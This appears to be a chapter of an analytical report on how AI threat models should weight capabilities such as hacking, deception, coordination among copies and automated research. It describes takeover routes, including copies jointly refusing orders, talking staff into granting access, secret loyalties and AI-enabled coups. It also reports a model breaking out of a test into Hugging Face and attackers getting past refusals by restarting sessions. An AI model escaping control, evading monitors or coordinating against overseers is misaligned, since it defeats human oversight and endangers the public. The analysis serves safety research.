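Hackers can use numbers in just this way, because they can attack many targets separately and need only a few successes. Suppose that an attack has a 0.1 per cent chance of working on any one organisation. The chance that it works at least once in 5,000 independent attempts is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

A human team might not think 5,000 attempts worth the trouble at those odds. Copies of an AI agent can make them cheaply.

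In late September 2026, officials had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of security fixes that software makers were releasing. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, in a post titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). The attackers used programs that let a language model operate hacking tools with little supervision. Security testers had designed such programs to check defences. Attackers ran them on cheap open models or on other models, buying access from illegal resellers.

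The NCSC found that these programs were faster and more thorough than human attackers working without them, and cheap to run in large numbers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). They also learned from their failures instantly. One of them, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October.

The attackers did not need to be very skilled. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) quotes Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, on an attack against a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without explaining how. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and used a flaw that let it insert its own commands into database requests. Loui added that if an older model refuses to help, an attacker can start a new session and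 try again. The restarted model has no record of the first request, whereas a human accomplice would remember it and might report it.

Little about these attacks was new except their speed, persistence and low cost. The NCSC said "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. So many rapid attempts are also easier for defenders to notice, though future tools may be stealthier.

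Defenders can use large numbers of AI agents too. Developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand weaknesses in October, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). But every organisation then has to install the fixes, and rushing can cause outages. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough to run by themselves.

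Attackers may not depend on old weaknesses for much longer. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which the NCSC published in December, warns that progress in the most advanced models changes the risks for all organisations.

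## Which AI capabilities threat models should weight most

The AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 succeeded mainly through persistence and low cost. Anyone watching only for clever new ways to break into computers could have missed them. AI companies decide what to watch for partly by using threat models, which describe how harm could occur and which capabilities it would require. The models affect what a company tests for, so giving the most weight to the wrong capability will misdirect its tests.

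### What threat models weight now

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that an AI system might use to take over the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. He thought a system that excelled at improving its own intelligence could acquire the other five.

Newer lists say less about outdoing the world and more about escaping supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, names seven capabilities that could help a system get beyond anyone's control:

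1. acting and planning without help
2. deceiving people
3. working out what people believe and want
4. knowing facts about itself and its situation, such as whether it is being tested
5. evading oversight
6. persuading people
7. making and maintaining copies of itself

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, adds three capabilities closer to Bostrom's: hacking, AI research, and gaining money and computing power.

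A system would need several of these capabilities together, as well as a tendency to use them against people and a position that gave it the opportunity. The chance of success therefore depends heavily on whichever part is weakest. Suppose that a takeover has three steps. A system has a 0.9 chance of making a good plan, then a 0.5 chance of hiding it, then a 0.02 chance of keeping its copies running once people try to switch them off:

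0.9 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.009

Perfect planning would raise the result only from 0.009 to 0.01, while increasing the last figure to 0.5 would raise it to 0.225, 25 times its original value. A threat model should therefore give extra weight to capabilities that would remove a bottleneck, even if they are less impressive than the ones AI systems already have. But no single formula covers every route to disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns against multiplying the same factors in every case, because a human who misuses AI can do great harm with a system that has hardly any autonomy.

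The leading companies have their own lists, and they disagree most about persuasion.

| Company framework | Main categories | Persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Removed |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Included, without risk levels |
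| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical and biological weapons, AI-accelerated research | No category of its own |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, AI research, harmful manipulation, misaligned reasoning | Added |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if it could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet this criterion and moved it to its ordinary usage rules. The revision divided safety experts, according to Fortune (2025), though some praised its clearer categories. OpenAI later addressed manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with European and Californian law. That framework calls the company's approach to manipulation "exploratory"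 and relies mostly on monitoring how people use its models after release.

Deaths and economic damage are a poor measure of power over others. If a group used AI to take over a government without bloodshed, the takeover might not meet the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm, even if nobody could ever remove the group from power.

The evidence that AI systems have the listed capabilities is uneven. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties on whether each measured what it was meant to measure, covered the whole property and would hold outside the laboratory. Deception had the broadest support but was still rated only "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality of the evidence, not the odds of disaster. Self-copying was rated "speculative" because the two studies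 found had conflicting results.

Uuk and colleagues also leaned against the view that models understand their own situation, since a model may only have memorised facts about itself. The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, finds that leading models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. The two disagree partly over definitions, because a model can recognise a test without knowing much else about itself. Uuk and colleagues covered models only up to mid-2025. They also point out that nobody can responsibly test the most dangerous abilities under fully realistic conditions, so the evidence may stay weak until an accident happens.

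### People with AI

The four tests from the beginning ask whether an advantage decided contests between otherwise equal sides, whether it works without consent, what else it needs and whether a lead lasts. History can help with all four, but its armies and firms never faced an opponent that would also work for them. People who confront an AI system will usually have AI systems too. A fifth test is therefore how large the system's edge is over people who use AI themselves:

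edge = what the system can do for itself ÷ what people can do with the AI they control

Suppose that a security expert finds 10 flaws in a program and an AI system finds 100. The system has a tenfold advantage over the expert working alone, but little or no advantage if the expert has a copy of the same system and also finds about 100. If the expert can only get or trust an older model that finds 40, the newer system finds 2.5 times as many.

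People may have to rely on older models for long periods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best models, depending on the capability, and outsiders can't use models that companies keep for internal use. People also lose time when they have to approve each step.

The AI on the human side may not be reliable either. Developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which makes it harder for people to tell whether the oversight works. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most security work, including defence against other models. If the monitoring model and the model it monitors are copies of one system with the same hidden fault, people could be almost defenceless even with excellent AI.

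In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Such a limit would require measuring this edge, but most current tests compare models with unaided people or with other models.

### Nine capabilities compared

The table applies all five tests. The last column gives the weight each capability deserves in a threat model about power over others. A model of terrorism would need different weights.

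| Capability | Has it decided contests between equals? | Does it work without consent? | What else does it need? | Does a lead last? | Edge over people with AI | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific insight | Seldom by itself | Only through weapons or tools | Laboratories, factories | Until others copy it | Small once results are public | Medium |
| Strategic planning | Partly, as in France in 1940 | Only through forces that obey | Soldiers, money or allies | Until opponents adapt | Small if both sides have AI planners | Medium |
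| Deception | It helped Pizarro seize Atahualpa | Yes | A victim who can't check | Until someone finds out | Large if people's AI checkers are unreliable | High |
| Persuasion | Only very close ones | Mostly not | An audience, and an office to win | Most of the effect fades | Small | Low |
| Coordination among copies | Probably, to judge by human and chimpanzee coalitions | Yes | Chips, a shared aim | While the copies keep running | Large if one model holds many posts | High |
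| Speed | Yes, where the loser had no second chance | Only if it directs force or hacking | Work that is mostly thinking | Briefly | Large where people must approve each step | Medium |
| Hacking | No clear case yet | Yes | Network access, weak security | Until targets install fixes | Large against slow defenders | High |
| Gaining resources | To a modest extent, in European wars after 1650 | Theft does, trade doesn't | Accounts, accomplices or legal standing | Until someone confiscates them | Small against rich firms with similar AI | Medium |
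| Automating AI research | Untested | Not directly | Chips, a developer's permission | It may grow | Large if the best system is secret | High |

Hacking deserves the high weight that companies already give it, although it has not yet decided a major contest. It works without the target's consent, needs little equipment and can give an AI system access to most of what it lacks, including computers, money and information. It can also disable the safeguards against other risks. The Preparedness Framework cites this as a reason for concern, because a model that could get past OpenAI's containment and monitoring would make every other risk harder to manage.

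An unreleased OpenAI model has since broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), nobody was monitoring the model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing some training for two weeks, putting its largest planned training run on hold and extending its monitoring, which takes roughly a fifth as much computing as the work being monitored.

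In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave the Astra model the top rating for hacking. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In February, the International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems could not yet combine the abilities needed to escape control. That may still be true, but the report's evidence on hacking is out of date.

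### Why coordination among copies should count for more

The lists above mention self-copying much more often than coordination among copies that a developer made deliberately. OpenAI comes closest to covering such coordination, with a research category that includes models "colluding with oversight models". But a system can become numerous without escaping, because its developer runs many useful copies and customers put them to work in thousands of organisations.

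Coalitions have repeatedly overpowered stronger individuals, and hunter-gatherers relied on little else to restrain bullies. Human plotters risk betrayal each time they recruit someone, but copies of an AI that already share an aim would not have to recruit anyone.

The guards of East show how much this could matter. Each of the chief's 60 guards obeys only if he expects at least 40 others to obey. If 20 refuse at once, the other 40 can each count on only 39 colleagues, so they stop obeying too. A human ringleader would have to win over 19 others. If each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the plot, it stays secret with a probability of

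0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.38

Now suppose that copies of one AI system hold 20 of the posts and share a hidden aim. If each could work out when the others would act, they could bring down the chief by all refusing on the same day, without first exchanging a message. They could do this even though they would be a minority, and none of them would need to be cleverer than a human guard.

Current AI systems often coordinate badly, even when researchers tell them to help one another. But AI sellers in Anthropic's experiment matched one another's prices without private messages, and Mythos 5 was much better than older models at sharing information. Nobody has shown that copies of a model doing real jobs share a hidden aim, so the high weight on coordination is based on how much copies with such an aim could achieve and how quickly AI systems are getting better at coordinating.

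People with AI could match the copies' numbers but might not match their unity, because two owners rarely want exactly the same thing. People's best defence is to avoid giving one system too many posts. If four unrelated systems hold 15 posts each and one refuses to obey, each of the other 45 guards can count on 44 colleagues and will carry on. This defence fails if two systems have the same fault, which can happen when companies train their models on one another's output. A threat model should therefore record what share of an army's, a ministry's or a data centre's work depends on one model, which testing a single copy cannot reveal.

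### Why mass persuasion should count for less

Persuasion doesn't seem to lead easily to obedience, so it doesn't deserve one of the highest weights in the table. Social manipulation was one of Bostrom's six superpowers, and AI systems have since out-argued champion debaters. But they did so mostly by writing more, most of AI's effect on opinions faded within months, and AI gained extra petition signatures mainly from people who already agreed.

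Persuasion also needs an institution to turn opinions into power. A chatbot that sways an election puts a candidate in office, not itself. If both candidates use chatbots, the effects roughly cancel. People with AI can use their own system to check doubtful claims, although many won't.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The debating experiments don't refute this prediction, because people give up very little by changing their minds about a policy or even signing a petition. OpenAI's decision to stop tracking mass persuasion is therefore easier to defend than its reason.

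Persuading a few important people is different. Suppose that 200 employees could each give an AI system wider access to a company's computers, and that it has a 1 per cent chance of talking any one of them into it. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gives in is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

An ability that would hardly affect an election could thus be enough to get past a company's security. Requiring two people to approve each change would cut the chance of a breach to about 1 per cent if the 200 employees worked in 100 fixed pairs. DeepMind's category of harmful manipulation, which focuses on high-stakes situations, is closer to this danger than a test of average opinion. A useful experiment would test whether a model can get trained staff to break a security rule when their own AI assistant is there to advise them.

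Much of this danger comes from deception, which threat models should still weight heavily. An employee who grants access because of a false story has not agreed to how that access is then used.

### Automated AI research

A system that is good at AI research could help produce a successor that is better at hacking, planning or deception. Research skill doesn't by itself make anyone obey the system, so its weight depends mostly on the other rows. It could also change how long a lead lasts, since the best systems would help build the next ones.

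OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for AI research ability. A model reaches the first if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches the second if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that hacking is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. The first research threshold requires only better security, which is a weak response to a capability that could strengthen all the others.

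In August 2026 OpenAI cited rapid progress in its internal research as one reason for strengthening its safeguards, but did not say how much of that progress came from AI.

Progress at the pace of the second threshold would make short leads more valuable. If ability doubles every six months, a leader three months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. At five times that pace, ability doubles every 1.2 months, and the same lead makes it about 5.7 times as capable. The lead in months would grow if only the leader had automated its research, and shrink if the rival could copy the results.

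Experiments could slow the acceleration, since each one needs chips and time. According to Amadori and colleagues, people who expect a runaway lead reply that AI could also ease shortages of computing power and energy, perhaps by speeding up the design and production of better chips. But factories would still have to make those chips before anyone could use them. As long as people control the chips, they can take the system's advice and share in its advantage.

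Automated AI research deserves a high weight, even though history offers no close precedent, because it could make the rest of the table out of date faster than people can revise it. The figures worth watching are the pace of improvement inside AI companies and the gap between their unreleased systems and those available to everyone else.

### Rival weightings

Someone with different expectations about AI could reasonably reject several of these weights. Amadori and colleagues sort expert views into three doctrines, each of which makes a different capability important. Experts in the dominance camp expect the first developer of superintelligence to control it and use it to overpower everyone else. Those in the extinction camp expect similar progress but think the developer will lose control. Those in the replacement camp expect AI to take over many human tasks without overturning the existing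 economic and political order.

Yudkowsky and Soares, whose view is close to the extinction doctrine, would give most of the weight to overwhelming intelligence. They can object that all the evidence in the table comes from contests between minds of roughly human ability. A chess beginner can safely predict that they will lose to Stockfish without knowing which move will lose the game. In the same way, a far superior mind might find a route to power that nobody has listed, and then get the factories or allies it needed. AI's recent proofs show that a machine can solve problems that a whole profession had failed to solve. If a much larger gap is coming, a threat model built around today's bottlenecks could underestimate the danger.

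Their prediction is hard to test because it concerns systems that nobody has built, but smaller gaps in ability can still provide evidence. Researchers could have a strong model try to defeat safeguards run by people with a much weaker one, then repeat the contest as the gap grows. If the people kept winning even as the stronger model's lead in science and strategy became enormous, that would count against the claim that intelligence overwhelms every other advantage. If the stronger model won regularly, especially by methods the defenders had not imagined, that would be a reason to give insight and planning more weight.

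Patel puts more weight on competition between firms. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), he argues that people overlook the collective advantages of AI, which have little to do with the intelligence of one system. A company could copy its best engineer a million times or give every branch a copy of its chief executive. It could also copy a whole firm that worked well, so good practices would spread much faster than they do among human firms. This fits the evidence on accumulated knowledge and on the difficulty of transferring management practices between firms. Automated firms could gain power this way without any plot, because customers would choose them for being cheaper.

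For the same reason, it fails the test of consent at first. Economic success would give such firms power over others only if people came to depend on them too heavily to refuse their terms or regulate them. Patel's weighting would look wrong if automated firms were free to compete for several years but did not outgrow firms in which people managed the same AI models. The case for it would also be weaker if automated firms grew very large but governments could still tax them, break them up and close them.

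Narayanan and Kapoor give most weight to how slowly organisations adopt new technology and how much control people keep. They expect a growing share of human work to be supervising AI, using audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. The autumn's cyberattacks support part of their case, because ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of those the NCSC had seen. Their view also explains why brilliant results in mathematics have so far given AI systems no power over anyone. If they are right, almost every entry in the column on the edge over people with AI should be "small", and people should spend more effort on making institutions resilient than on preparing for a takeover.

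The Hugging Face breach is some evidence against them, but it is not decisive. OpenAI, a leading company, had neglected to monitor the model, so the breach doesn't show that a model can defeat monitoring. A model that repeatedly escaped from a well-monitored system would be much stronger evidence. So would armies, banks and hospitals handing critical decisions to AI within a year or two without keeping a practical way to take them back. Programming shows that adoption can be very fast where the work is digital and easy to test, so adoption in those institutions deserves more attention than the average pace across the economy.

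Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar fear people more than machines. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), they argue that a small group could use AI to seize power in three ways:

1. A head of state or company could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to that one person.
2. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve everyone, then wait until the army or government depends on them.
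3. A few people could keep the most advanced systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons.

Their argument relies less on unproven steps than the other three. It doesn't require a machine with goals of its own, and the plotters could start with the offices, money and legal standing that an AI system lacks. Would-be dictators have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and obedient AI copies could remove that check. This argument raises the weight of coordination among copies and of secret leads in every row of the table. It also shows that a perfectly obedient system can be dangerous, so a threat model that tests only for disobedience will miss that danger.

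Such a coup would be less likely if armies and ministries bought AI from several independent suppliers, if outside auditors showed that they could reliably find secret loyalties planted by testers, or if the systems refused unlawful orders even from the person at the top. The third route would be much harder if rivals and the public always had models nearly as good as the best ones. None of this would prevent an ordinary coup, but the plotters would again need help from people who could refuse.
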